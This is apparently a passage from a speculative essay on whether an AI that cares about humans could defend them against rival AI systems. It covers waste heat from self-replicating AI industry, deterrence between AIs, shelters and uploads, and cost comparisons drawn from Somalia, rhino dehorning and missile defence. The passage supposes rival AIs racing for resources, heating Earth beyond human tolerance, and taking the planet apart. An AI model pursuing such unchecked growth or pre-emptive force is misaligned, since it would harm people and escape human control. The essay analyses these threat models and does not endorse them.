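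According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), the world's energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025. This works out at about 19 terawatts. One percent of the absorbed sunlight is 1,200 terawatts, or about 63 times as much, so energy use would reach that level after six doublings. The warming then increases quickly:

| Doublings from today | Energy use in terawatts | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks |
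|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 0.016 percent | 0.01 degrees |
| 6 | 1,200 | 1 percent | 0.6 degrees |
| 8 | 4,900 | 4 percent | 2.5 degrees |
| 9 | 9,700 | 8 percent | 5 degrees |
| 10 | 19,000 | 16 percent | 10 degrees |
| 12 | 78,000 | 64 percent | 34 degrees |

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) uses simple models to study Earth-like planets where energy use keeps growing exponentially. In these models, waste heat raises the planet's temperature, which harms living things and eventually causes the planet to lose its liquid water.

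The table shows the warming that Earth would eventually reach. The oceans take decades or longer to warm, so if industry doubled every year, the measured warming at any time would be far below the table's figures. Anyone enforcing a limit would have to measure the heat that industry gives off, because by the time the air was dangerously hot, industry could already be many times too large.

The effect on humans also depends on the energy source. Fossil fuels would ruin the climate through carbon dioxide long before their direct heat became important, so the table best describes an economy that runs on nuclear power. Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but they take up land. At 20 percent efficiency and an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, supplying 1,200 terawatts would take 30 million square kilometres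 of panels, about the area of Africa. An AI economy that ran on solar power could therefore avoid overheating people but leave them much less land for farming.

### How soon the sixth doubling could come

Energy use has historically grown about tenfold each century, doubling every 30 years. The physicist Tom Murphy calculates that energy use would reach 1,000 terawatts by 2200 at that rate, according to UC San Diego. Several researchers expect automated industry to grow much faster.

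Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 to calculate how quickly the economy could reproduce itself, including the robots. He finds that output could double about every year, or closer to every two years without fossil fuels. An economy that could manufacture its workers could reinvest much more of its output than today's economy does. About four fifths of output now goes to consumption, partly because new factories are of little use without new workers to staff them.

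The start would be slower, because the robots and the machine tools that make them are scarce. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and two more to double again. If the next four doublings took one to two years each, the sixth doubling would come 10 to 14 years after AI became able to do all human work.

*When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, two researchers at the institute Forethought, discusses the case for doubling times as short as a week and the limits that natural resources might impose. It describes three phases. AI first directs human workers, then runs machines that can reproduce themselves, and finally builds things with atomic precision. Six weekly doublings would take a month and a half.

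A commenter on Soares's post doubted that growth would get so far, arguing that real growth follows an S-shaped curve, which constraints such as energy, materials, cooling and regulation could flatten. Another commenter agreed about the shape but expected the curve to flatten much later. The effect on the climate depends on whether it would flatten before the sixth doubling.

Binder considers a case where one task in 20 still needs a human, so output could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That is only a little over four doublings, so growth would stall before the heat reached 1 percent of absorbed sunlight. Binder expects that someone would have automated the remaining tasks by then, but his tables cannot show this because they describe the 2017 economy, in which people did the work. His result is a maximum growth rate for a fully automated version of that economy. He leaves out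 the rising cost of extracting raw materials, though mining is only about 1 percent of output. But he also assumes no new technology, which makes his estimate cautious in that respect.

### One climate for every AI

All the AI systems on Earth would heat the same atmosphere. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), a speculative essay on AI and waste heat, describes the room left for growth as the most heat that Earth's ecology can tolerate minus all the heat that people and machines give off. The essay doesn't estimate that maximum. In one of the futures it describes, society treats any unused room as wasted computing power and fills almost all of it.

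A caring AI could not prevent this by restricting its own industry. Suppose it owns a tenth of all industry when the total reaches 1,200 terawatts, and it shuts everything down. If the other systems double their industry every year, they will bring the total back to 1,200 terawatts in eight weeks. The caring AI will have given up all its industry, and the weather will have been slightly cooler only during those eight weeks.

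It would therefore have to restrain every other AI system that was able to grow. Even a small exception could be disastrous. If all the others stopped at 1,200 terawatts and one system with 12 terawatts kept doubling every year, it would add another 1,200 terawatts in less than seven years. Binder sees a similar difficulty in banning automated industry, because it could be built almost anywhere and a country that allowed it would become far richer than its neighbours.

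The rival in this case can harm people without attacking them, by running more factories on land it already owns, so defences around human towns would not help. To deter it, the caring AI would have to threaten a loss larger than the value of further growth. A system that forgoes one doubling gives up as much industry as it already has, and in a race it could also lose the lead. Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles yearly gives four times the production, and that production can be turned into weapons.

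The AI systems might agree on a limit because hot surroundings make machines harder to cool, but that limit could be much too high for people. The Spectator summarises a story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book in which fusion-powered generators copy themselves every hour until the oceans boil and only machines can stand the heat.

Zhu and Zhu hope that AI would make room for more computing by reducing waste elsewhere, for example by planning better routes for cargo ships. They argue that if each joule spent on computing saved ten joules, more computing would cool the planet. This could help at first, but people use only 19 terawatts in total, so even if AI eliminated all of it, the saving would be less than 2 percent of 1,200 terawatts.

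Moving industry into space would help for longer. Zhu and Zhu describe it as a way to keep the heat of computing away from the biosphere. However, machines in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiation, so a gigawatt-scale data centre would need several square kilometres of cooling fins. The data centre would also have to run long enough to make up for the heat of its launch. Once industry could grow well in space, a limit on Earth would deprive rivals of much less, and the caring AI could enforce it with a smaller threat.

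### Smaller things to protect

The caring AI could also use Greenblatt's cheaper options, shelters and uploads, to protect people without protecting the planet. The power figures below are rough and depend on the assumptions listed after the table.

| What the caring AI protects | Power a rival could gain by taking it | Exposure to attack | What humans lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole Earth | 170,000 terawatts of sunlight | A known orbit, open air and a climate that any AI on Earth can heat | Nothing |
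| Shelters on Earth | About 80 terawatts | Few sites, which depend on machines for air, food and cooling | The outdoors, most wildlife and most of the places they live |
| Settlements in space | About 80 terawatts | Able to move and spread out, but a broken hull is deadly | Earth |
| Uploads | 0.2 to 8 terawatts | Easy to hide and copy, but also to steal or alter | Their bodies and, in many people's view, their lives |

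The figure for shelters is based on indoor farms that turn 1 percent of the energy they use into food. At that rate, feeding eight billion people takes 80 terawatts, about a two-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Shelters could also protect people from some of the heat, so the caring AI would no longer need to stop every rival from growing. The shelters would still fail if a rival took the planet apart, and a hotter surface would make them harder to cool.

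Shelters would also take a much larger share of the available power early on than they would of the Sun's output. When all industry uses 1,200 terawatts, a caring AI that owns a tenth of it has 120 terawatts. Sheltering everyone would take two thirds of that, not counting construction or defence. The AI might need less if it could make food without plants, or if it sheltered only some people.

Settlements away from Earth would let the caring AI give up the planet entirely, removing the rival's main reason for conflict with it over humans. Even at 1,000 tonnes per person, mostly for radiation shielding, settlements for everyone would use less than a hundred-thousandth of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. But moving people would be slow. At a million passengers a day, emptying Earth would take 22 years, while industry that doubled every year would complete six doublings in six years.

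Uploading humans would do the most to reduce what a rival AI could gain by attacking them. Zhu and Zhu say a human brain uses 20 watts and a modern AI processor more than 1,000. Eight billion uploads would use 0.16 terawatts at 20 watts each, or 8 terawatts at 1,000 watts each. A caring AI could protect uploads much as it protected itself, by hiding copies in many places. But the copies would create a new danger, because a rival that stole one could run it, change it or hold it hostage.

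Nobody knows how to upload a person, and the method would have to work before the climate failed. Many people might also refuse. A caring AI that counted an unwanted upload as a death, as Redwood Research does, would still have to keep those people's bodies alive. If one person in a hundred refused, the AI would have to shelter 80 million people, and their food would take 0.8 terawatts on the same assumption about farming.

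## What guarding has cost compared with feeding: Somalia and rhinoceroses

No AI system has ever had to defend people from another, so there are no records of what it would cost. But people have sometimes paid both to keep other people or animals alive and to protect them from armed attackers. In Somalia between 1992 and 1995, foreign governments fed a starving population and sent troops to guard the food. In the wildlife reserves around South Africa's Kruger National Park, conservationists guard rhinoceroses from poachers who want their horns.

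### The bill for Somalia

Rebels overthrew Somalia's president, Siad Barre, in January 1991 and then fought one another. A famine followed, and gunmen attacked relief workers and stole food. In December 1992 a US-led force landed to secure the ports and relief centres. It had about 38,000 troops at its peak, 26,000 of them American, according to *Peace Operations* (1994), an audit by the General Accounting Office for the US Congress. A UN force with an authorised strength of 28,000 took over in May 1993 and left in March 1995.

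A later audit, GAO's *Peace Operations* (1996), lists US spending on Somalia by fiscal year, which starts in the previous October. In the table below, the Defense Department's costs and US payments for the UN force count as guarding, and spending by USAID, the American aid agency, counts as feeding. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Defense Department | Payments for the UN force | USAID | Guarding per dollar of feeding |
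|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 1.6 | 0 | 64.7 | $0.02 |
| 1993 | 943.1 | 40.9 | 103.7 | $9.50 |
| 1994 | 528.0 | 330.9 | 44.9 | $19.10 |
| 1995 | 49.4 | 16.9 | 25.8 | $2.60 |
| Total | 1,522.1 | 388.7 | 239.1 | $8.00 |

The United States therefore spent about eight times as much on guarding as on feeding. The Defense Department counted only the costs that the operation added, so the figure leaves out the soldiers' normal pay and the price of ships and aircraft it already had. This makes the figure comparable to what a caring AI with a standing force would spend on protection.

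The ratio is rough, partly because GAO did not verify the agencies' figures. Some of the military money paid for flying in food and repairing ports, and some of USAID's paid for clearing mines and setting up a police force. Relief agencies also hired armed guards. The State Department spent another $49 million, partly on people who had fled their homes. The UN had paid back $52.6 million by August 1995, and the United States still owed $94 million for the UN force. The ratio is between about 6.4 and 8.4, depending on which of these last three sums you include.

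The ratio for all countries together was probably lower, because the United States led the military operation while other donors paid for much of the food. The United Nations puts the net cost of its 1993–95 force at $1.6 billion, including the American payments. The US-led force cost the United States another $692 million, bringing the total to about $2.3 billion. Donors gave at least $625 million to the UN's relief appeals in 1992 and 1993, so the ratio on these figures is a little under four. The figures leave out what other countries spent on the US-led force and any relief given after 1993 or outside the appeals.

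Somalia is also an extreme case. GAO's figures for three other operations in those years, counted in the same way, give about $4.50 of guarding per dollar of feeding in the former Yugoslavia, $2.10 in Haiti and $1.30 in Rwanda. Spending on guards shows what the protectors were willing to pay, which can be much less than safety would have cost. In Rwanda, where the figure is lowest, the small UN force did not stop the 1994 genocide, in which hundreds of thousands of people died.

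### Why food was worth stealing

Food is normally too heavy and cheap to be worth stealing at gunpoint. In Somalia, however, scarcity had raised food prices by 500 percent, The Christian Science Monitor's *Somalia Crisis Prompts Novel Approach to Aid* reported in September 1992. The high prices encouraged merchants to hoard food, which made it scarcer. A senior American official described women collecting rations from relief agencies and being shot for them on the way home.

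Relief officials planned to make food less valuable by flooding Somalia with it, giving some away and selling some to local wholesalers. Andrew Natsios of USAID expected that merchants who heard about the plan would sell their hoards before the price fell. Free food had already lowered prices by as much as a third where agencies handed it out. Selling through merchants had another advantage because clan leaders needed the merchants and already protected them.

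The Red Cross made looting less rewarding in a different way. It served much of its food cooked, from about 900 community kitchens, partly because looters were after dry rations. Looters gain little from stealing porridge because, unlike dry rice, it doesn't keep for months and isn't easy to sell.

These measures targeted the motive for theft, so they could in principle have reduced the need for guards. But troops arrived a few months later, the drought ended, and farmers began to grow more food, so nobody can separate the effect of lower prices from the effects of these other changes.

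### What the factions added

The US-led force quickly secured the main relief centres, and deaths from starvation fell sharply in many areas, but the force covered only about 40 percent of the country. The UN force that replaced it had fewer troops and a much larger task, which was to operate throughout Somalia, disarm the factions and help rebuild a government.

Leaders of 15 political movements signed a disarmament agreement in March 1993, but General Mohamed Farah Aidid's faction refused to carry it out. According to the United Nations, attackers apparently from his militia killed 25 Pakistani soldiers on 5 June. On 3 October militiamen with automatic weapons and rocket-propelled grenades shot down two American helicopters, and 18 American soldiers died in the fighting. The United States sent tanks and more aircraft, and announced that it would withdraw its forces by the end of March 1994.

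In November 1993 the UN Secretary-General gave the Security Council three options for the force:

- It could keep the ability to disarm factions by force in case they didn't cooperate. This would take the existing troops plus another brigade, at about $1 billion a year.
- It could rely on voluntary disarmament and use force only in self-defence. This would take about 16,000 troops and considerably less money.
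- It could guard only the main ports and airports and keep supply routes open, with the cooperation of local authorities. This would take about 5,000 troops and cost less again.

Somalis needed the same amount of food under each option, but the options differed in how much the force would try to do and how much resistance it had to be ready for. The UN had estimated that its whole relief and rehabilitation programme for March to December 1993 would cost $166.5 million, or about $200 million a year. The first option would have cost about five times as much.

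American spending fits this pattern. Between fiscal 1993 and fiscal 1994, USAID's spending on Somalia fell by more than half, while spending on guarding fell by only about 13 percent. However, some of the 1994 payments to the UN may have been for earlier months.

The cost of guarding in Somalia therefore followed the strength of the factions more closely than the value of the food. But the factions were no longer fighting mainly over food. The protectors had tried to disarm them, which would have deprived Aidid of his best means of controlling territory and perhaps ruling the country. That was worth far more to him than a convoy of grain. A caring AI that tried to make Earth safe by disarming its rivals could also give them more to fight over, since even a rival with no interest in Earth would fight to keep its weapons.

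### Guarding rhinoceroses

Poachers kill rhinos because the horn sells for a very high price. *Dehorning reduces rhino poaching* (Kuiper, Haussmann and colleagues, 2025) covers 11 reserves in the Greater Kruger area. Poachers killed 1,985 rhinos there from 2017 to 2023, an average of about 6.5 percent of the population each year.

The reserves spent at least $74 million on protection between 2017 and 2021, or about $3,120 per rhino per year. Most of the money went to finding and catching poachers. The reserves had more than 500 anti-poaching rangers at work at any time, and over the period they installed 671 cameras and used 47 tracking dogs. They gave staff 5,562 lie-detector tests and dismissed 129 people who failed. Rangers and police arrested more than 700 poachers.

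Kuiper and colleagues found no statistical evidence that any of this reduced poaching. They compared each reserve's quarterly poaching with how intensively it used 11 kinds of protection. Only removing horns had a clear effect. The study could have missed benefits from the other ten, because the data were sparse and the managers had not set up an experiment. For example, if reserves hired more rangers when poaching got worse, the rangers could look useless even if they saved many animals. Reserves that spent more in total had slightly less poaching.

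The study gives no figure for upkeep, so we can't calculate a ratio like Somalia's from it. The rhinos find their own food, and the main cost of keeping them is the land, which someone could otherwise farm. The $3,120 a year spent on guarding is far more than the cost of their food, which is almost nothing, but it might be modest compared with what the land could earn if farmed.

### Removing the horn

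Vets removed the horns of 2,284 rhinos in eight of the reserves. They sedate the animal, cut off both horns with a chainsaw above the part that grows, and wake it with an antidote. The horns grow back, so they repeat this about every 18 months. Each operation costs about $570, or $380 per rhino per year, which is roughly an eighth of what the reserves spent on all protection.

Seven reserves each dehorned almost all their rhinos within a month or two, two of them in early 2019, two in late 2019 and three in mid-2022. Kuiper and colleagues looked for a sudden change in poaching just after each dehorning. An outside event, such as a fall in the price of horn, would be unlikely to coincide with all these dates. Poaching fell by about 78 percent, with a plausible range of 38 to 92 percent. The comparison of all 11 kinds of protection gave a similar result, 75 percent. Poachers also entered the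 reserves less often after dehorning.

Over the whole period, a rhino with horns had a 13 percent chance of being killed by poachers in a given year, compared with 0.6 percent for a dehorned rhino. Dehorning used about 1.2 percent of the $74 million. Kuiper and colleagues estimate that it saved between 70 and 134 rhinos in the first year, at a median cost of $7,133 each.

A made-up example shows why removing the horn can work better than adding patrols. Suppose a poacher would earn $10,000 from a horn and would pay $20,000 to avoid prison. If he has a 20 percent chance of being caught before he can sell it, his expected profit is $4,000 (0.8 × $10,000 − 0.2 × $20,000). If extra patrols raise the chance of capture to 30 percent, his expected profit falls to $1,000, so he still poaches. If the reserve instead keeps the original patrols and reduces the horn to a stump worth $2,000, he expects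 to lose $2,400 and does not poach.

Patrols also depend on someone spotting the poacher, catching him, and getting him convicted. Corrupt staff can tell him where the rangers and cameras are, and a court may release him on bail. Even a conviction does not restore a lost horn. An author quoted in the University of Oxford's *Study finds dehorning rhinos drastically reduces poaching* (2025) recommends looking for ways to make poaching less profitable as well as riskier.

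Dehorned rhinos still need patrols. In the example, a poacher who faced no risk would still go after the $2,000 stump. In practice, vets leave 5 to 15 centimetres of horn, and poachers killed 111 dehorned rhinos. All but four of them died in Kruger National Park in 2022 and 2023, where vets had dehorned only about half of the rhinos in the previous 18 months. Poachers there killed horned and dehorned rhinos at similar rates. Kuiper and colleagues suggest that gangs from Mozambique may have been more willing to take stumps and less able to hunt elsewhere.

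Poachers' alternatives matter because some poaching may have moved elsewhere. It seems to have increased in Hluhluwe-iMfolozi Park, which has South Africa's second-largest rhino population. Poaching across the 11 reserves still fell as dehorning increased, but nobody knows how well dehorning would work if poachers could not reach any horned rhinos. A rival AI that had already used every other source of energy nearby would be like a poacher who could hunt only dehorned rhinos, for the stumps of their horns.

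The rhino evidence therefore favours the view that danger depends on the value of the prize. Poachers were no weaker the month after a reserve dehorned its rhinos, yet they killed far fewer of them. This drop is also the best evidence here for the deterrence formula's claim that a smaller prize needs a smaller defence, although it tests only the direction of the effect, not the exact proportion.

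Moving people into shelters or away from Earth would similarly reduce what a rival could gain by attacking, though people would give up far more than a rhino does when it loses its horn. Dehorning would not protect rhinos from someone who wanted them dead for reasons other than their horns.

### Poor attackers and strong protectors

Somalia and the rhino reserves are too unusual to give a general ratio of guarding costs to feeding costs, even for humans. They attracted attention because the attacks there were so serious, and a great deal of food reaches people without any troops. An average ratio that included those deliveries would be much lower.

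The poachers also differed from the attackers to expect in a conflict between AI systems. Kuiper and colleagues point to poverty and inequality, which give criminal gangs a large supply of recruits. Arresting 700 poachers does little good if others are ready to replace them, and people with very little may accept a high risk of prison. A rival AI with factories across the solar system would have much more to lose, so it could be easier to deter with threats of punishment, but it would also be far harder to stop by force.

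Both sets of protectors were much richer than the people they faced. The United States could easily replace two helicopters, and no poaching gang could defeat the South African army. A caring AI might have no such advantage over its rivals, and against a rival as strong as itself, even a ratio of eight to one could be much too low.

The Somali factions got the United States to withdraw by inflicting more losses than its government was willing to accept, though they never came close to defeating it in a war. The government announced the withdrawal within days of losing 18 soldiers.

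## Whether a planet of humans can be defended cheaply

A caring AI's ability to defend humans against an equally strong rival would depend on the offence-defence balance, which varies with the weapons and the distance to the rival. Defenders do best at intergalactic distances, the largest anyone has considered.

### War between galaxies

The researcher Beren Millidge argued in a November 2025 essay that war in space mostly favours the defender. He imagined two equally advanced civilisations, one in the Milky Way and the other in Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. The attacker can use lasers, near-light-speed projectiles, or invasion ships.

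Each weapon has a weakness when fired or launched from 2.5 million light-years away. A laser gives no warning, but the attacker has to aim using light that left the target 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Projectiles can steer as they approach, but they are slower than light, so the defender can see them coming. Invasion ships have to slow down before they arrive, which makes them easy to detect.

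The defender's best protection is to disperse. Its people would live away from stars, in billions of small habitats that change course at random. A network of telescopes would watch for projectiles, and lasers would heat one side of each one so that the escaping vapour pushed it off course. A small push is enough, because space is so empty that a projectile that misses will probably never hit anything.

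*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned review of the physics in Millidge's essay, raises nine objections but concludes that he is probably right about the defender's advantage. One of its main objections is that laser beams spread out. A beam of wavelength λ from a mirror of width D has, after travelling a distance L, a radius of about

r = 1.22 × λL / D

According to the review, Millidge assumed that mirrors about 1,000 km wide could focus a beam on a spot a few hundred kilometres across in another galaxy. For infrared light with a wavelength of a millionth of a metre, the formula gives the spot a radius of 29 million km, about 75 times the distance to the Moon. A spot with a radius of 300 km would require a mirror nearly 100 million km wide. The review's own figure is at least a thousand times larger, which seems to be a mistake, but the objection holds either way. The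 objection strengthens Millidge's conclusion, because it means attacks between galaxies are harder.

The review also disputes that deflecting a projectile is easy. In its example, a million-tonne projectile approaches at 90 percent of the speed of light, and the defenders have about 4,000 seconds to shift its path by 100 km. They would have to push it sideways at 25 metres per second, which the review estimates would take 10²⁰ joules, about as much energy as the world uses in two months. But the projectile carries about 10²⁶ joules, so the attacker would still have used about a million times as much energy as the defender.

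Another objection is that Millidge assumed the two sides were equal, which makes a stalemate likely. A caring AI might be as strong as its rival overall, but if it will use only a millionth of its resources to protect humans, the two sides will be very unequal in any fight over Earth.

### The same weapons at short range

Much of the defender's advantage comes from distance, and a rival in the solar system would be much closer. The table shows how old an attacker's information about the target's position would be when its laser arrived. It also shows how much warning a target that saw the launch would get of a projectile travelling at 90 percent of the speed of light.

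| Where the attacker is | Age of the laser's aim | Warning of the projectile |
|---|---|---|
| Andromeda | 5 million years | 280,000 years |
| The nearest star | 8 years | 6 months |
| Neptune | 8 hours | 28 minutes |
| The Moon | 2.6 seconds | 0.14 seconds |

The first of these delays does not protect Earth even at long range, because an attacker can calculate where the planet will be. Beams also spread much less over short distances. Even a mirror 3 cm wide would keep a beam within the Earth's disc over the distance from the Sun to Earth.

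The planet's size also makes projectiles harder to deflect. If the projectile in the review's example were heading for the centre of the Earth, the defenders would have to shift its path by about 6,400 km instead of 100 km. On the review's figures, that would take 64 times as much energy, delivered within about an hour. The lasers would need roughly nine times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth, so the defenders could not rely on the planet's own energy. They would also have to spot the projectile nearly twice as far away as Pluto to have at least 4,000 seconds left when its light reached them.

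A caring AI with solar collectors in space could do much better. The same lasers would use about four billionths of the Sun's output for that hour. If the AI controls a large part of the Sun's energy, this is well within an allocation of one millionth. The attacker would need about 18,000 times as much energy to launch the projectile as the AI would need to deflect it.

But a rival with 5 percent of the Sun's output could save up enough energy in a day to launch about 14,000 of these projectiles. If they all arrived within the same hour, deflecting them would take about 60 times the caring AI's budget. The calculation ignores energy losses on both sides, but it shows how a defender could have an enormous advantage against each projectile and still be unable to stop them all.

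Weapons launched from within the solar system would probably be much slower, because there is little room to accelerate them. Slower objects give more warning and take less force to turn aside. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid to test this, at a cost of about $325 million. The asteroid, about 160 metres wide, changed speed by 2.7 millimetres per second. A change that small moves a rock about 85 km in a year, so moving it by the radius of the Earth would take roughly 75 years. That might be enough for a natural asteroid discovered early, but a rival could steer its rock back on course.

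A laser beam can't be pushed aside, so a caring AI would have to destroy the giant laser that Barten describes or stop the rival from building it. That would require watching the whole solar system for such devices and being willing to strike before they were finished.

### Lessons from satellites

Military officers have had a similar argument about satellites, the only things in space that anyone currently needs to defend. Brian Goodman, a major in the US Space Force, argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* (2024) that attackers are gaining the advantage because weapons cost much less than the satellites they destroy, spacecraft are becoming more mobile, and better tracking makes satellites impossible to hide.

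One of Goodman's examples is from 2008, when the United States shot down one of its own satellites. The satellite was worth hundreds of millions of dollars and the operation cost $40 million to $60 million, so he conservatively estimates the ratio of attack to defence at one to four. However, this compares the cost of the attack with the price of the target, while the offence-defence balance depends on what it would have cost to protect the satellite. Similarly, a cheap lighter can burn down a $400,000 house, but the cost of preventing fires depends on smoke alarms and sprinklers.

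*In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) also argues that attackers have the advantage in space. Defenders on Earth can hide, fortify their positions and stay close to their supplies, but space is transparent and remote, which removes most of these benefits. Kleitz therefore recommends that defenders counterattack immediately instead of relying on passive protection. A caring AI that followed this advice would have to maintain forces that could hurt its rival, and the rival might see them as preparations for an attack. *Colder Wars* goes further and claims that mutual deterrence would fail in space, making pre-emptive strikes almost certain.

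The US Army officer Brad Townsend, in *Space* (2018), accepts most of the facts behind this view. A satellite follows a predictable orbit, has little room for armour, may already be out of date when it launches, and will always cost more than the projectile that destroys it. But Townsend thinks losing one satellite matters little if others can do its work. There were 1,738 working satellites in mid-2017, up from around 500 in 2008, and users could switch many kinds of signal between them within moments. He later argued in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma* (2020) that the balance between attack and defence was nearly neutral and would shift towards defence as countries and companies launched more satellites.

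The two sides disagree partly because they are defending different things. Goodman has expensive individual satellites in mind, while Townsend wants to preserve a service that many satellites can provide. A caring AI might defend its own computing in Townsend's way, by spreading the work across thousands of machines and replacing any it lost. Humans are more like Goodman's satellites. If a rival destroyed a city, the remaining cities could take over its factories' work but could not replace the people who died.

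Moving some people into space would spread them out but also expose them to new dangers. Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* points out that a large enough hole in a colony's dome could kill thousands. Earth's atmosphere and bulk help protect it, although its gravity makes anything falling from space hit harder. The article suggests that every side would lose more from a war in space than it could gain. This is less reassuring if the rival is an AI system, because its machines need no air and so don't depend on fragile habitats.

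### Ten missiles for $1.2 trillion

Missile defence gives the best available figures for how the cost of stopping an attack rises with the attack's size. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile shield, later named Golden Dome, to protect the United States from adversaries of every size. The country already had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to stop long-range missiles. According to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*, even a moderately large attack would overwhelm them.

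In May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of government plans for Congress, calculated that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. About 60 percent of the money would go on interceptors in space, meant to hit ballistic missiles in their first three to five minutes of flight, while their engines are still burning.

Golden Dome's space layer would have 7,800 satellites and could engage only about ten missiles launched at nearly the same time. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes CBO's explanation. To reach a missile within a few minutes, an interceptor has to be in a low orbit and close to the launch site. But satellites in low orbits can't stay above one place, so most of them are over the wrong part of the world at any moment. Firing two interceptors at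 each of ten missiles requires 20 in range, and keeping 20 in range requires 7,800 in orbit. The thin air at this height also slows the satellites down, so they last only about five years. Keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take roughly 30,000 satellites.

These satellites would cost an average of $22 million each. Launching them would make up less than 5 percent of the space layer's cost, so cheaper rockets would save little. The layer would cost $743 billion, or about $74 billion for each of the ten missiles.

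If the number of satellites and their cost rose in proportion to the number of missiles, a space layer that could stop 300 missiles at once would need 234,000 satellites and cost about $22 trillion over 20 years. CBO doesn't make this calculation, and the true figure could be lower. Mass production might make each satellite cheaper, and different satellites could engage missiles launched from widely separated places. An attacker trying to overwhelm the system could rule out the second saving by launching its missiles close together.

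The system's second layer is also limited, with 60 interceptors at each of three ground sites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. CBO concludes that even with all its layers, the system could not fully counter a large attack by Russia or China. The War Zone adds that the satellites might need protection themselves, and CBO's total does not include that cost.

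Others have reached very different totals. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, estimated the cost of six possible systems. His estimate for the most ambitious, a robust defence against all threats, was $3.6 trillion over 20 years, according to Erwin (2025) in *The spreadsheet behind the Golden Dome sticker shock*. Harrison found that the cost depends on the area covered, the number and types of weapons, and how well the system has to survive damage. Small changes in these assumptions could alter the total by hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Defence Industry Europe's *American Enterprise Institute report warns Golden Dome missile defence project could cost*.

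The Pentagon estimates that Golden Dome will cost $185 billion over ten years. In August 2026 David Mosher of the Congressional Budget Office said his office had estimated the cost of the president's order, not the Pentagon's plan, and that the Pentagon had refused to meet his staff (Federal News Network, *Golden Dome cost estimate draws Pentagon pushback*, 2026). The next day General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, called the outside estimates false because they do not describe what he is building. He has conceded that interceptors in space may be too expensive to build (Defense One, 2026).

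In September 2026 Guetlein gave the first public details of the plan. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that its priorities are attacks by rogue states and "decapitation" strikes, which are surprise attacks on the country's leaders. The Pentagon aims to finish the first stage by 2028 and a second, with newer technology, by 2035. The three totals therefore pay for different amounts of protection:

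| Estimate | Total | Average per year | Attack the system is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | $185 billion over 10 years | $18.5 billion | First, decapitation strikes and attacks by rogue states |
| CBO | $1.2 trillion over 20 years | $60 billion | A limited attack, with about ten missiles at once for the space layer |
| Harrison's most ambitious design | $3.6 trillion over 20 years | $180 billion | Missiles and aircraft of all kinds |

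Protecting leaders against a surprise attack would help them survive to order retaliation. The United States would still depend on the threat of retaliation to protect most of its people from Russia and China, because a shield that could stop all their missiles would be so expensive.

CBO's system would cost about $175 a year for each American, which is cheap compared with the more than $7,000 a year that each spends on food. But if the space layer had to stop 300 missiles instead of ten, and its cost rose in proportion, that layer alone would cost about $3,300 per person per year, while the cost of food would stay the same.

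### When adding defence is worthwhile

Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, proposed a test for missile defences in 1985. Stopping one more missile should cost the defender less than adding that missile costs the attacker. If a defence fails this test, the attacker can respond to each improvement by building more weapons, and the defender will always spend more than the attacker.

If ten missiles costing $100 million each require $743 billion of interceptors in space, and each additional missile requires another $74.3 billion, the defender has to spend over 700 times as much as the attacker. The ratio would be the same even if an AI economy could build both satellites and missiles for a thousandth of today's prices. To improve it, the defending AI would need a better kind of defence, such as interceptors fast enough to reach a missile from much further away.

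The ratio might be even worse. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors government spending, told Responsible Statecraft that covering the whole United States could take as many as 1,000 interceptors in space for every missile fired. Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Could Cost $3.6 Trillion* (2025) reports that the Soviet Union had found a way to overwhelm Reagan's missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, at 5 percent of its cost. Defence would then cost 20 times as much as attack, but nobody built the shield, so nobody could test the claim.

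CBO expects that other countries might react to a new shield by building more missiles. Smaller adversaries could do so to improve the chances of a missile getting through, and larger ones to make sure they could still overwhelm the system.

Nitze's test matters most when the attacker is determined to keep up, as nuclear powers are because they believe their survival depends on their missiles. A rival that wanted only Earth's sunlight would stop adding weapons once they cost more than the sunlight was worth, so a defence that failed the test could still deter it. But a defence that passed the test could still be too expensive for a caring AI. If each dollar of defence stopped $10 of attack, an AI that spent one millionth of all resources on defence could stop an attack that used one hundred-thousandth of them. A rival willing to use a thousandth could launch an attack 100 times as large.

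### Software that can be repaired once for everyone

Once someone has found a software flaw and written a repair, copying the repair to other computers costs almost nothing, whereas cities have no comparable defense against missiles. If finding and repairing each of 10,000 flaws cost $50,000, the total would be $500 million, or five cents for each of ten billion devices. More attackers exploiting the same flaws would not raise that cost. If an attack succeeds, the owner may be able to erase the machine and restore its contents from a backup.

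Security fixes reach machines slowly, and some machines never get them. A water company might run the same control system for 20 years because it can't shut off the water to replace it. People also depend on machines that a caring AI might not need for itself, including those in hospitals, farms and food warehouses. The AI would have to take these over, replace them or persuade their owners to keep them up to date.

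Otto and SammyDMartin think attackers currently have a moderate advantage. Better AI could help either side, since attackers and software owners can both use it to find flaws. But new software may add flaws faster than anyone can remove them. There is little evidence on how much defenders spend to stop a given amount of attack, so it is hard to say whether protecting software is becoming cheaper or more expensive.

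### Bodies that cannot be restored

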